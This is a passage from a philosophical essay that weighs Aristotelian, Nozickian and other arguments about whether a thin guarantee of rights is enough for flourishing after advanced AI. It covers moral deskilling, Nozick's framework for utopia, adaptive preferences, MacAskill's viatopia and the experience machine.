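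However, the objection to a minimal floor needs only the claim that flourishing is an activity, which Aristotle also supports without relying on the function argument. He points out that a person could have every virtue and sleep through life, and that nobody would call that person happy except to defend a theory. He also compares living well to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete, even if someone stronger is watching. Likewise, a person can have the means and ability to live well without doing so.

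Aristotle argues that we become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. Sight is different, because we have it before we use it. We are naturally able to acquire virtues, and we develop them fully through habit. A stone has no such ability to rise, so nobody could train it to do so by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. Practice can also go wrong, since playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. Learners therefore need teachers, and Aristotle thinks the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

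This account seems circular, because a person would already have to be just to do just things. Aristotle answers with an example from grammar. Someone can produce a correct sentence by chance or at another person's suggestion, but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar. Virtue has stricter conditions, since the person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. People who rely on the earpiece may know what they are doing, but they don't act from a settled character and probably don't choose the act for its own sake. The grammar example also shows how an adviser could help, since learners often begin by acting on someone else's suggestion. The adviser might train their judgement if it gradually gave less advice, but would replace their judgement if it never stopped advising them.

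Aristotle treats the external goods that flourishing requires as equipment for acting well. He thinks it is impossible, or at least not easy, to act nobly without friends, money and political power, though modest amounts are enough.

The equipment for virtue also includes opportunities to practise it, which a floor may not supply. Generous people need money to give away, brave people need power, and temperate people need opportunity. If machines have removed poverty and danger, a generous person has few people to help and a brave one has little to face. Patience and fairness would still be useful because people would still have neighbours and children, although Aristotle thinks gods would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Abundance would therefore narrow the range of virtues people could practise without eliminating virtue.

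Aristotle says in the *Politics* that the state begins in "the bare needs of life" and continues for the sake of a good life. On this view, a guarantee of survival, resources and liberty addresses why people first formed political communities but not why they keep them. He also says that anyone who asks about the best state must first decide which life is best. Defenders of a minimal floor reverse this order by leaving later people to work out what the good life is. Their plan assumes that those people will deliberate well, which depends partly on their upbringing under the institutions built around the floor.

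### Practices and moral deskilling

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which helped revive Aristotelian ethics, explains the virtues without the function argument. MacIntyre begins with practices, which are complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. Farming is a practice, but planting turnips is not. Each practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it and can recognise only with experience of it. People can get external goods, such as money and status, in many other ways.

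MacIntyre's main example is a child whom an adult rewards with sweets for playing chess. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it makes sense to cheat whenever nobody will notice. If the child comes to enjoy the strategy and the contest, cheating defeats the purpose of playing. MacIntyre thinks people need honesty, courage and justice to get the internal goods of any practice, because they have to admit their weaknesses, take risks and recognise when others are better. On his account, the virtues are the acquired qualities that enable people to attain these goods.

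In this sense, a guarantee can distribute sweets but not the enjoyment of chess. MacIntyre's theory nevertheless supports a fairly favorable view of the future in which people are busy but machines do everything that matters. Chess is still a practice although computers have long been able to beat every human player, so a tournament in that future could have real internal goods if the game were rich enough. The theory also does not easily distinguish good practices from bad ones. MacIntyre admits that some practices may be evil, so he adds that people must fit their practices into a whole life and a tradition of thinking about what is good.

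In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) applies the idea of learning by practice to technology. She notes that twentieth-century automation lowered the economic value of machinists' and artisans' skills while encouraging new skills in engineering and office work. She argues that information technology could do something similar to moral skills. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

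People need moral skills to develop practical wisdom, and they acquire those skills through repeated use, so they lose practice when a machine makes decisions for them. Vallor discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. To take a domestic case, a daughter who looks after her elderly father has to decide many times a week whether to insist or let him have his way. If a robot cares for him instead, he may be just as comfortable, but she no longer makes those decisions.

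People who are losing a skill may notice because they remember having it. A generation raised among machines that settled every quarrel and planned every act of kindness would have no such memory, so its members might feel perfectly competent. If they had to decide whether to revise the floor, they would need the judgement they had never developed.

Vallor presents this as a hypothesis about a technology that could also improve moral skills, but she worries that market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcome. Her argument does not establish how much skill people actually lose, which would have to be measured. In a later lecture announced by the University of Oslo, she asks whether ethical AI should aim at machines that are humane towards us or machines that help us become more humane. Most of Cotton-Barratt's twelve principles concern the first aim, because they set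 out what others must provide for people or refrain from doing to them. Principle 8 offers opportunities to learn, and principle 11 secures decisions with real consequences, but neither addresses how people become capable of deciding well.

Principle 2 may even hinder moral education. It forbids altering anyone's mental processes without consent, and raising a child does that for years before the child can consent. The principle is surely not meant to outlaw moral education, but an exemption for upbringing would have to distinguish forming a mind from manipulating it, which is difficult without some view of what a well-formed mind is like.

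### AI as an intelligent tool

The fullest application of Aristotle to AI is *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), a white paper by the historian Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas. They describe human beings as social, reasoning and communicating animals who flourish by freely exercising these capacities. They think a political community exists to provide the conditions every member needs to flourish, including material resources, education and institutions.

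Ober and Tasioulas defend human rights, which MacIntyre had rejected as incompatible with Aristotelian ethics, but they consider rights incomplete. They think rights must be justified by an account of human flourishing, and that rights leave out much of what people expect from one another. A carer could respect all of an elderly man's rights and still lack patience and kindness. A pristine landscape may be a common good that nobody has a right to. They similarly object to making "safety" the main goal of AI regulation, because that goal barely specifies what good AI is supposed to do.

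A defender of the twelve principles can accept all of this and still argue that rights, even if they are only part of ethics, are the only part anyone should make permanent, especially since no court can order a carer to be kind.

Ober and Tasioulas propose that AI should be an "intelligent tool". People should first work out together which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable, and then use AI to pursue those ends more effectively. Machines could take over dangerous, demeaning and tedious tasks, but they should not systematically replace people in work, personal relationships, art or politics, because these activities have value apart from their results. A universal basic income might replace lost wages, but Ober and Tasioulas doubt that it would replace the achievement, friendship and self-esteem that people get from work. They also worry that judges would lose their judicial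 virtues if machines decided cases, which is part of their argument for a human right to a human decision.

Ober and Tasioulas's most detailed example of an institution that forms people is democratic Athens. A Council of 500 citizens, chosen by lot, drafted business for the Assembly. Members served for a year and could serve at most twice in their lives, so a large share of citizens took a turn. Between 6,000 and 8,000 of roughly 30,000 citizens attended each Assembly meeting. Athens excluded women and owned public slaves, so Ober and Tasioulas do not want to copy it wholesale. They suggest that AI could bring some of this participation to modern states by selecting random panels of citizens and explaining each issue in terms that suit each person. They think AI could also help with civic education but could not create the motivation for it.

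None of the twelve principles guarantees a right to take part in government, unless principle 11 is read broadly to require that human choices shape collective outcomes. Aristotelians would regard this as one of the floor's biggest gaps. A society governed by a benevolent machine could protect everyone's speech and assembly, but its citizens would never learn how to rule or how to accept the rule of their equals.

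The white paper is less helpful about the world after very powerful AI arrives. Ober and Tasioulas oppose building AI with the full range of human intellectual capacities, and they argue that using such an AI as a tool would be a kind of slavery. Their contrast between people and machines is based on 2024 systems such as GPT-4, and they do not rule out more capable ones. But the objection to a minimal floor would still apply if machines judged as well as people or better. It may even become more important as AI improves, because better machines give people more reason to stop judging for themselves. Keeping people in charge would also mean giving up more.

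### Whether a guarantee can help

If nobody can confer virtue on anyone else, an extensive guarantee can't supply it any more than a minimal one can. A right to be courageous, for example, would be absurd. This looks like a serious problem for Aristotelians who want more than a minimal guarantee, since their own argument seems to imply that adding to it would be pointless.

Defenders of a guarantee can reply that it could protect the conditions in which people form virtues, such as teachers, time, responsible roles and institutions in which citizens take turns governing. A town can provide instruments and lessons even though nobody can guarantee that a child will become a good musician. Aristotle says that anyone with a normal capacity for virtue can achieve happiness through "a certain kind of study and care", and a community can make both easier.

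In *Tool or Tyrant*, Brendan McCord agrees that AI cannot simply grant people the activities that make life good, but he has more faith in liberty and markets. McCord chairs the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the white paper, and he gave his reply at the Athens conference built around it. He fears a "soft despotism" in which people become passive under a caring administration, so he defends individual autonomy and a generous sphere of freedom. He argues that markets have provided medicine, leisure and access to creative works, and that traditions that support excellence tend to develop without central direction. On this view, an ambitious programme to form citizens could produce the passivity it was meant to prevent.

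The disagreement depends largely on what free people do when machines can meet all their needs. If they continue to form teams, choirs and councils on their own, a thin guarantee with strong liberties may be enough. If they mostly leave such activities to machines, those liberties will protect choices that slowly weaken their ability to choose. McCord's historical examples come from societies where people still had to work and depend on one another, so they are limited evidence about a society where nobody has to.

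Aristotle's own solution was much more coercive. He thought arguments rarely change people whose habits are already bad, so law should regulate the upbringing and occupations of the young and continue to regulate adults. He praised Sparta for being almost the only state to take the matter seriously. Ober and Tasioulas disagree with him, because a coerced choice cannot count as virtuous. Aristotle could reply that people later come to choose for themselves what they were first compelled to do. This is plausible for children, whose parents make them share their toys long before they want to. But for adults, someone would have to decide who was still in training, and it would be dangerous to build that power into a permanent floor.

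Protecting responsible roles raises a further difficulty, because inexperienced people make mistakes that harm others. Patients already accept some of this risk when junior doctors treat them, since medicine will need experienced doctors later. If machines will always be better doctors, that justification disappears, and an Aristotelian must argue that developing the doctor's own judgement is worth some extra risk to the patient. That claim is much harder to defend, though it may not be needed in areas such as friendship, local politics and family life, where much of the value lies in people doing these things themselves.

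### Which human nature sets the standard

An argument from human nature also depends on that nature staying the same. Suppose engineers can create people who have no wish to deliberate and are at their best when resting and obeying. If present human nature is the standard, these people live badly, but it is unclear why they should measure themselves by a nature they don't have. If their own nature is the standard, they flourish, and designers could make any degraded future a good one by altering its inhabitants to suit it.

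Ober and Tasioulas have two main reasons for opposing attempts to transcend human nature, such as uploading minds or turning people into cyborgs. The first is that being biologically human is essential to who each of us is, so someone who overcame their human nature would in effect cease to exist. The second is that the change would be risky, because we do not know what ethics would look like for the resulting beings.

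Philosophers disagree about the first reason, since many think a person could survive a complete change of body if their memories and character continued. Even if it is right, it applies only to people who already exist, because a newly designed person who never had a human nature has not lost one. Principle 2 has the same gap. The second reason supports caution, but it weakens as people learn more about the results of small changes, so it would justify a long delay more easily than a permanent ban.

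A different Aristotelian reply bases the standard on practical reason instead of the whole human animal. Any being that can ask how it should live has a reason to keep that ability, because without it, it could not notice or correct its other mistakes. Engineers who created people unable to deliberate would therefore deprive them and their descendants of the means to object. This argument works against the docile people and the wireheads, but it allows many physical changes that Ober and Tasioulas would oppose. It has some support in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle tells readers to live as far as possible by the divine element in them.

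The drawback is that the standard is no longer distinctively human. A race of solitary reasoners with no friends or families could meet it, but much of what Aristotelians value about friendship, care and courage depends on our being vulnerable animals who need one another. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre rejected Aristotle's biology and based the virtues on practices and traditions. He concluded in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that this had been a mistake, because an account of the virtues has to begin from human dependence and vulnerability. If people could engineer away that dependence and vulnerability, Aristotelians would have to show that the loss was bad without relying on its being unnatural.

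### The argument from nature and slavery

Aristotle's most notorious argument from nature defended slavery. As Ober and Tasioulas explain, he claimed that some people are intelligent enough to carry out complex instructions but cannot deliberate about which ends are worth pursuing. He concluded that these people were living tools who benefited from having a master. Yet he admitted that observers could not tell natural slaves from anyone else, and he knew that actual slaves and masters were not on the friendly terms his theory described.

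Ober and Tasioulas suggest that Aristotle accepted slavery because he saw no other way to supply citizens with external goods. Someone had to do the work, and he thought that working under another person's direction prevented people from developing virtue. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and lyres could play by themselves. Such machines would remove his economic reason for slavery, unless they became capable enough to count as slaves themselves.

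Modern Aristotelians reply that Aristotle misapplied his own theory when he defended slavery. If all human beings can reason about how to live, then an ethics based on that capacity condemns slavery and supports the same guarantees for everyone. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the theory because of who invented it. If Aristotle had honestly applied his account of deliberation to the people around him, he could hardly have concluded that some of them were natural slaves.

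But the episode also shows how easily writers can mistake the social arrangements they depend on for part of human nature. Slaves had few chances to exercise judgement in public, which could make it look as if they lacked judgement. A present-day author might make a smaller mistake of this kind by treating paid work or national politics as permanent human needs because no familiar society has managed without them. Ober and Tasioulas say that any account of human nature must remain open to revision, especially in the light of what people in other times and places have thought. That is a sensible answer to the problem of slavery, and it also gives Aristotelians a reason to be wary of writing their account of human nature into a guarantee that nobody can amend.

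## The case for keeping the floor thin

Defenders of a thin guarantee share this wariness about permanence. Many of them value friendship, knowledge and good judgement as highly as perfectionists do, and disagree with perfectionists mainly about what a permanent text should contain.

### Room above the floor

The simplest defence of a thin floor is that it sets a minimum without limiting what people can pursue beyond it. A law that entitles everyone to clean water doesn't stop anyone from making wine. If advanced AI lets people uphold the twelve principles with as few resources as Cotton-Barratt hopes, later generations could devote nearly everything they have to art, science or whatever else they think worthwhile.

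This reply accepts the permission charge but denies that it is a criticism. Perfectionists answer with the displacement charge. The best historical parallel comes from Samuel Moyn's *Not Enough* (2018), a history of economic and social rights. Moyn distinguishes sufficiency, which concerns how far a person is from having nothing, from equality, which concerns how much people have compared with one another. The welfare states of the mid-twentieth century pursued both, though they excluded many people because of their race or gender. After the 1970s, human rights groups helped make sufficiency a global cause, while most governments gave up trying to limit the gap between rich and poor.

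Moyn imagines a modern Croesus who owns everything in the world. Croesus hates torture, would never consent to a police state, and gives everyone food, water, health care and even holidays. He violates nobody's human rights, yet Moyn finds his generosity deeply flawed alongside such extreme inequality.

Very powerful AI could make a Croesus more likely, since whoever owned it might be able to uphold most of the twelve principles at trivial cost. This might make agreement easier, but it would also let the owner grant the floor early and then treat every further demand as unreasonable.

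Moyn's history supports a weaker conclusion than perfectionists need. He calls human rights a "powerless companion" of free-market policy and denies that they caused its success. In *Human Rights Are Not Enough* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, he adds that it was not the job of human rights activists to save the left from its own mistakes. Part of his evidence is that writers used "socialism" far more often than "human rights" until late in the twentieth century, and that "human rights" overtook it around the end of the Cold War.

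The legal scholar Eric Posner (2018), in *Neoliberalism and Human Rights*, explains the same timing differently. He thinks the failures of communist states had already discredited socialism, and that human rights were what remained of left-wing reform. He finds no evidence in Moyn's book that a more egalitarian human rights movement could have stopped the turn to free markets. If Posner is right, reformers settled for the minimum after the larger ambition had collapsed.

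Gráinne de Búrca (2018), in *Shaming Human Rights*, objects that activists rarely separate human rights from economic equality. People who campaign against racial discrimination in the United States also campaign about schools, health and jobs. She mentions Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as politicians who support both human rights and a more equal economy. Their example shows that a person can defend a minimum without giving up a larger goal, but it doesn't show how often people do so.

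Moyn's argument about the order of reforms is more useful to perfectionists. Parfit had suggested that societies could build a minimum first and limit inequality later. Moyn replies that the history of welfare states shows the need to pursue both at once. Voters who feel that society treats them unfairly may refuse to pay for even a basic minimum, so the minimum may not survive unless inequality is also limited. Posner doubts the political part of this argument because the recent populist backlash has come mostly from the right and seems to him more a reaction against cosmopolitanism than against inequality.

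The parallel with perfectionist goods is also imperfect. Rich people had an obvious interest in settling for a minimum that left their wealth alone, but no comparable group opposes discovery or friendship. On the other hand, poor people usually know that others have more, while people in a stagnant culture may not know that anything is missing. People might therefore resist the loss of perfectionist ambition less than they resisted the loss of equality.

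Some people who want to keep the future open count on this kind of contentment. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Jordan Arel (2025) argues that most people are "satisficers", content once their core needs are met. AI could therefore satisfy nearly everyone cheaply, which would win support for a stable society that gradually worked out how the long-term future should go. Arel expects progress to continue because people's everyday choices have, on the whole, improved science, ethics and living standards. But the people who made those choices mostly had unmet needs. If people are satisfied as easily as Arel expects, they could lose much of their motive for the reflection that is supposed to follow.

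The displacement objection therefore remains a plausible but unproven prediction. The obstruction objection also remains, because the principles forbid some things as well as allowing others. Being free to fund an orchestra doesn't help someone who wants to ban the wirehead's implant.

### Communities with higher aims

A second defence of a thin floor relies on what people could build above it. In his preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick admits that a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else, may seem "pale and unexciting". He tries to show that it is inspiring because it leaves people free to create many different utopias. As Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought that people differ too much for any single community to be ideal for everyone, and his examples of such different people include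 Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell.

Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reconstructs Nozick's argument in steps:

1. Suppose that anyone can create a world, with people in it, by imagining it.
2. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own.
3. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world where they would rather live.
4. A stable world is therefore the best possible world for each of its members, by that member's own standards.
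5. People's standards differ, so there will be many such worlds.

In real life, people form communities instead of imagining worlds, and a minimal state stops them from using force on one another. A more extensive state would rule out some community that somebody might want. Kukathas notes in *E pluribus plurum* that Nozick presents this argument as independent of his earlier argument from individual rights. Defenders of a thin guarantee can therefore use it without accepting his views on property or taxation.

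The argument leaves perfectionists with a lot of freedom. They could found a university town, a monastery or a colony of violin-makers, and set strict conditions for membership. Nozick allows "missionaries", who want to persuade everyone else to share their ideal, and restricts only "imperialists", who would use force. Bader points out that even imperialists can live in a community run on their own principles, as long as they don't impose those principles on outsiders.

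John Stuart Mill gave a more perfectionist reason for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people develop judgement by making choices, and that "experiments in living" reveal which ways of life are worthwhile. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to a group of islands, each a community that lives under its own authority and tolerates the others. For Kukathas, the communities need not be liberal, but their members must be free to leave.

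This freedom is less valuable if people lack the means to use it. In Nozick's imaginary model, moving is almost no burden, so anyone who stays in a world must think it the best available. Bader observes that real people may stay in a community only because leaving would be too great a burden. A thin guarantee that includes resources and medical care would reduce this problem. It would also help answer Jonathan Wolff's objection, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, that a minimal state with a pure free market would be a nightmare for many old, sick and poor people. For both reasons, the twelve principles provide a better framework for experiments than Nozick's own state does.

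Leaving a community takes more than money. A person also has to be able to picture another life, judge whether it would be better and cope with strangers. A young man whose community has taught him that outsiders are wicked may have the fare to the next town and still never consider going. Children are the hardest case. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that Nozick's framework would include highly illiberal communities, with the state protecting each person's right to leave. But children did not choose their community, and its adults shape the abilities they would need to leave it.

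Kukathas accepts that leaving a community may mean losing a great deal, but denies that this loss makes people any less free to go. Anyone who rejects that answer has to add something to the floor. Principle 8 already gives children access to knowledge. Requiring that they also be taught to compare different ways of life would help to secure the exercise of judgement, and so make the guarantee thicker.

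Perfectionists also object that some goods need a whole culture. One person can play the cello, but a living musical tradition needs teachers, composers, instrument-makers and knowledgeable audiences. A large population may make this less of a problem. If only one person in ten thousand wanted such a culture, a population of ten billion would still contain a million of them, and classical Athens sustained a rich culture with far fewer citizens. If those million people could find one another and live together, their culture might do very well.

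Bader explains that Nozick's framework can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not everyone's preferences about how other people live, because those preferences conflict. Having many communities doesn't help someone who wants humanity as a whole to remain curious. The framework therefore favours people whose ambitions are limited to their own community. Bader accepts that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

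He also finds that many states more extensive than Nozick's would leave room for utopian experiments. Freedom to experiment is therefore a good reason to reject a guarantee that prescribes one way of life, but not to choose the thinnest guarantee available. For example, a floor that paid for public observatories would still leave people free to take no interest in astronomy.

The communities weaken the displacement objection most, since ambitious people would have somewhere to go and like-minded people to join. The only projects still obstructed would be those that need force or the cooperation of people who would rather not take part. The communities don't answer the objection about permission, because Nozick's standard applies only to institutions. Bader notes that a world could meet it and still be miserable in other respects. By that standard, a town of wireheads counts as one of the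 utopias if its residents wouldn't rather live anywhere else.

### Choice and adapted preferences

Defenders of a thin guarantee can say that this result is acceptable because the wireheads chose their life and nobody else has the authority to overrule them. Rosa Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) helps explain why they might object even to gentle perfectionism. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes people. Primary recognition respect requires it to let them live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect requires it to recognise that their preferences may be valuable even when they conflict with an official list of goods.

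A thick guarantee that only offered opportunities would show primary recognition respect, because nobody would have to take them. But it could still fail to show secondary recognition respect. If a state's founding document said that a life without friendship is deficient, then on Terlazzo's view the state would wrong a hermit who wants no friends, even if it left him entirely alone.

Perfectionists reply that a preference shaped by hardship, which philosophers call an adaptive preference, is poor evidence of what is good for someone. Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Few people would conclude from this that the women didn't need a school.

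However, people also adapt in sensible ways. Nussbaum's example is a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. The child and the women have both adjusted to what was possible, so adjustment alone can't be the problem. Nussbaum concludes that we need an account of justice and central goods to tell the cases apart. Terlazzo argues that this reintroduces perfectionism, because preferences become suspect when they conflict with the list of central goods.

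If a thin guarantee contains no account of the good, its defenders can't use it to distinguish contentment from resignation. Perfectionists can make the distinction, but only by assuming that their list of goods is right, which the dissenters deny.

The idea of adaptive preferences also fits the test futures less well than perfectionists might hope. Terlazzo notes that Nussbaum's examples all involve unjust deprivation. The first wireheads were rich, healthy and well informed, so even if their choice was wrong, deprivation did not cause it. A better match is someone born late in the stagnant civilisation, who has never met a person with a new idea and doesn't miss the experience. But nobody has withheld from her anything that other people have.

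Designed preferences are more troubling. In Nozick's model, nobody may specify the preferences of the people in an imagined world, because a creator could then make them regard it as the best possible world, and any world would count as a utopia. Engineers who could design minds could break this rule in reality. They could fill a dull community with people designed to want nothing else, then cite the fact that nobody left as evidence that the community was good.

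Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss the same problem for artificial minds in a passage quoted in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*. They argue that informed consent may fail to protect even an AI as capable as a human adult if someone has engineered the consent, or if an unusually compliant mind can copy itself to meet market demand. The second case doesn't require anyone to alter an existing mind. Given enough computers, a mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber today's human population in about a month. Almost everyone in the resulting society might be content, but their contentment would mostly reflect which mind had copied itself.

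A defender can reply, correctly, that nobody chooses their first preferences, since genes and parents shape them. But parents rarely control them so precisely, and seldom profit from a child who cannot object. A thin guarantee could address the worst cases by forbidding anyone to design a mind to consent to mistreatment. The rule would need an idea of mistreatment that doesn't depend on the new mind's preferences, much as Mill needed a limit on consent to explain why people may not sell themselves into slavery.

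Choice therefore answers the obstruction charge where informed adults chose for themselves, because respect for people is a serious reason to accept that the floor stops others from overruling them. Respect provides no such reason when designers choose the preferences of minds that don't yet exist, because limiting the designers would not overrule those minds. A community could still cite its right under principle 12 to embrace radical enhancement, in which case the floor would protect the designers. The permission charge still stands in both cases, except for people who already believe that only getting what one wants makes a life good.

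### The risk of a permanent mistake

The defence from uncertainty does not depend on liberal ideas about choice. A convinced perfectionist could still think nobody knows enough to write the list. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Viatopia* that every generation has included people confident they could describe a perfect society, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser people later. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, so a permanent guarantee he drafted might have protected masters.

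MacAskill also rejects the opposite policy of solving urgent problems one at a time. Very advanced AI would create many large problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which mattered most. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to allow time for wiser decisions. He proposes aiming for viatopia as a stage on the way to a near-best future, much as a teenager gets an education before knowing what career to choose.

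MacAskill describes a viatopia by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. Societies might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, including a wide range of possible futures and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

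The case for waiting depends on how likely later people are to find and adopt the right list of goods, as a simple calculation (not MacAskill's) shows. Suppose a permanent thick guarantee is worth +1 if its list is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a thin guarantee that nobody ever improves is worth 0. If the drafters have an 80 per cent chance of getting the list right, the expected value of the thick guarantee is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A thin guarantee leads to +1 if later people find and adopt the right list, so if we assume they never adopt a wrong one, its expected value equals the chance that they adopt the right one.

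Suppose the drafters of a thick guarantee have an 80 per cent chance of being right, a wrong permanent list would do as much harm as a right one would do good, and waiting would do neither if later people failed. Waiting is then better only if later people have more than a 60 per cent chance of success. If the drafters have only a 60 per cent chance of being right, later people need just over a 20 per cent chance. If a wrong list would do four times as much harm as a right one would do good, the thick guarantee has an expected value of zero even at 80 per cent, and any chance of later success justifies waiting.

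The argument therefore depends on later people being able and willing to think about the good life, which a thin guarantee may not ensure. MacAskill's provisional list is more demanding than the twelve principles here. He wants society to cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, whereas principle 8 secures only access to knowledge. An Aristotelian would see much of this as education in practical wisdom. MacAskill wants it because it helps people find a good future, and an Aristotelian also thinks that exercising judgement is part of a good future. Both therefore have a reason to add it to the guarantee.

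Perfectionists argue that an open future doesn't stay open by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) predicts a loss of human influence that could happen without anyone intending it, because competition could cause much of it. Suppose one hospital lets an AI system make its diagnoses and becomes faster and cheaper. Its rivals follow to avoid losing patients, and young doctors stop learning to diagnose. Each hospital has made a sensible decision, but after forty years nobody is left who could teach the skill. The same process could remove people's ability to write laws, judge arguments or run a school.

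Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area can make losses in another harder to reverse. For example, people who rely on AI for news and culture may find it harder to see how much economic influence they have lost. Arel, who is much more hopeful, also expects powerful AI to amplify some harmful trends under present institutions, including addictive products and apps that compete for attention. If these predictions are right, the longer people wait, the less likely they are to find and adopt the right list.

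Delay can also rule out agreements that are possible now. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such agreements to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. While the United States and China are both unsure who will end up more powerful, each has a reason to promise to share, but once one has won, it has much less reason to do so. Perfectionists could make the same argument about protecting universities or self-government, because the people who will later control most resources do not yet know that they will.

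The same essay acknowledges the danger that people will commit themselves before they are wise enough. As safeguards, it proposes a test of understanding, a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and a way to cancel agreements that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A thick guarantee with similar limits would be a smaller gamble than one that prescribed a whole way of life. It might reserve a modest share of resources for schools and research and require each generation to vote on whether to continue it.

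The defence from uncertainty answers the permission charge well as long as the floor is a stage on the way to something else, since a dull period is tolerable if it eventually ends. But the defence also makes the displacement objection more serious. The case for waiting relies on later people's ambition and judgement, and competition and dependence on AI could wear these down even if everyone honoured the floor.

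Uncertainty also makes the obstruction charge harder to answer, because drafters who may be wrong about friendship or discovery may also be wrong about principle 12. A thin guarantee contains fewer claims that could be false, but anyone convinced by MacAskill's argument still has a reason to let later generations amend even a thin floor.

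## Whether a life of engineered bliss is a bad life

If wireheads live well, a floor that lets people become wireheads permits nothing bad, and it hardly matters that the floor also forbids others from stopping them. Many hedonists would accept that wireheads live well. Most other philosophers would not, and for fifty years their usual reason has been Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

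### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached, believing she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her next experiences from a large library. Everyone else can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them.

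Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he thinks their refusal shows that more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside. We want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to the question of whether someone who has spent years in the machine is brave, kind or witty. Many people also want contact with something deeper than a man-made world.

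He then imagines better machines. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine would bring about whatever we would have achieved. He is most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. He tentatively concludes that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality. An Aristotelian could readily accept this conclusion.

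Many people's refusal to enter the experience machine doesn't prove that hedonism is false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people value wealth, but that doesn't make someone who is indifferent to it mistaken. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which holds that reality matters to so many people because it is valuable. This inference fails if something else explains their refusal better.

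In a 1989 version, Nozick asks whether life on the experience machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best. Someone who would plug in to escape torture can still answer no. Nozick doesn't object to short visits, and he finds the machine somewhat less objectionable, but not acceptable, if everyone is in the same tank and shares one illusion. He also says that we want reality because it is important, and that its importance doesn't come only from our wanting it.

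### A tank and an implant

It seems to Nozick's customer that she is climbing mountains and falling in love, although she is doing neither. The wirehead, by contrast, feels intense pleasure without even seeming to do anything, and he may know exactly where the pleasure comes from.

Part of Nozick's case against the experience machine doesn't apply to the wirehead, because nobody is deceiving him. Nozick describes a man who is happy only because his friends pretend to admire his art and his wife hides her affairs, a life few of us would want for our children. If the wirehead's life is bad, it is because of what he no longer does and what he has stopped being. Those losses are at least as large as those of the machine's customer, who still has the experience of planning and caring about things.

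The twelve principles may treat these two people oddly. An AI that ran Nozick's machine would deceive its customer for decades at her own request, and it is unclear whether this would excuse the deception under principle 3. On a strict reading, the principles forbid a machine that offers apparent friendship and discovery but allow an implant that offers neither.

### What people choose when the case changes

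For decades, philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse Nozick's machine, but few tested this. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, anonymously surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in four university classes. Each student read one of seven cases. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality.

The students' reasons for choosing reality weaken the result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who chose reality rejected something the case had stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a good hedonist reason. Weijers also counted some students as over-imaginative because they found the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, because Nozick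 himself objected to living in an artificial world.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested a different explanation, status quo bias (an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are), by reversing the case. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave.

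De Brigard put versions of this question to 72 American undergraduates. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose it. This result is weak evidence of status quo bias, though writers often quote it as such, because almost anyone would prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The version in which the real person was a millionaire in Monaco is more informative, because half the students still preferred to stay in the machine. In another version, which emphasised that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

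Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Weijers asked the students to ignore Boris's family and friends and say what would be best for Boris himself. A small majority, 54.5 per cent, chose the machine.

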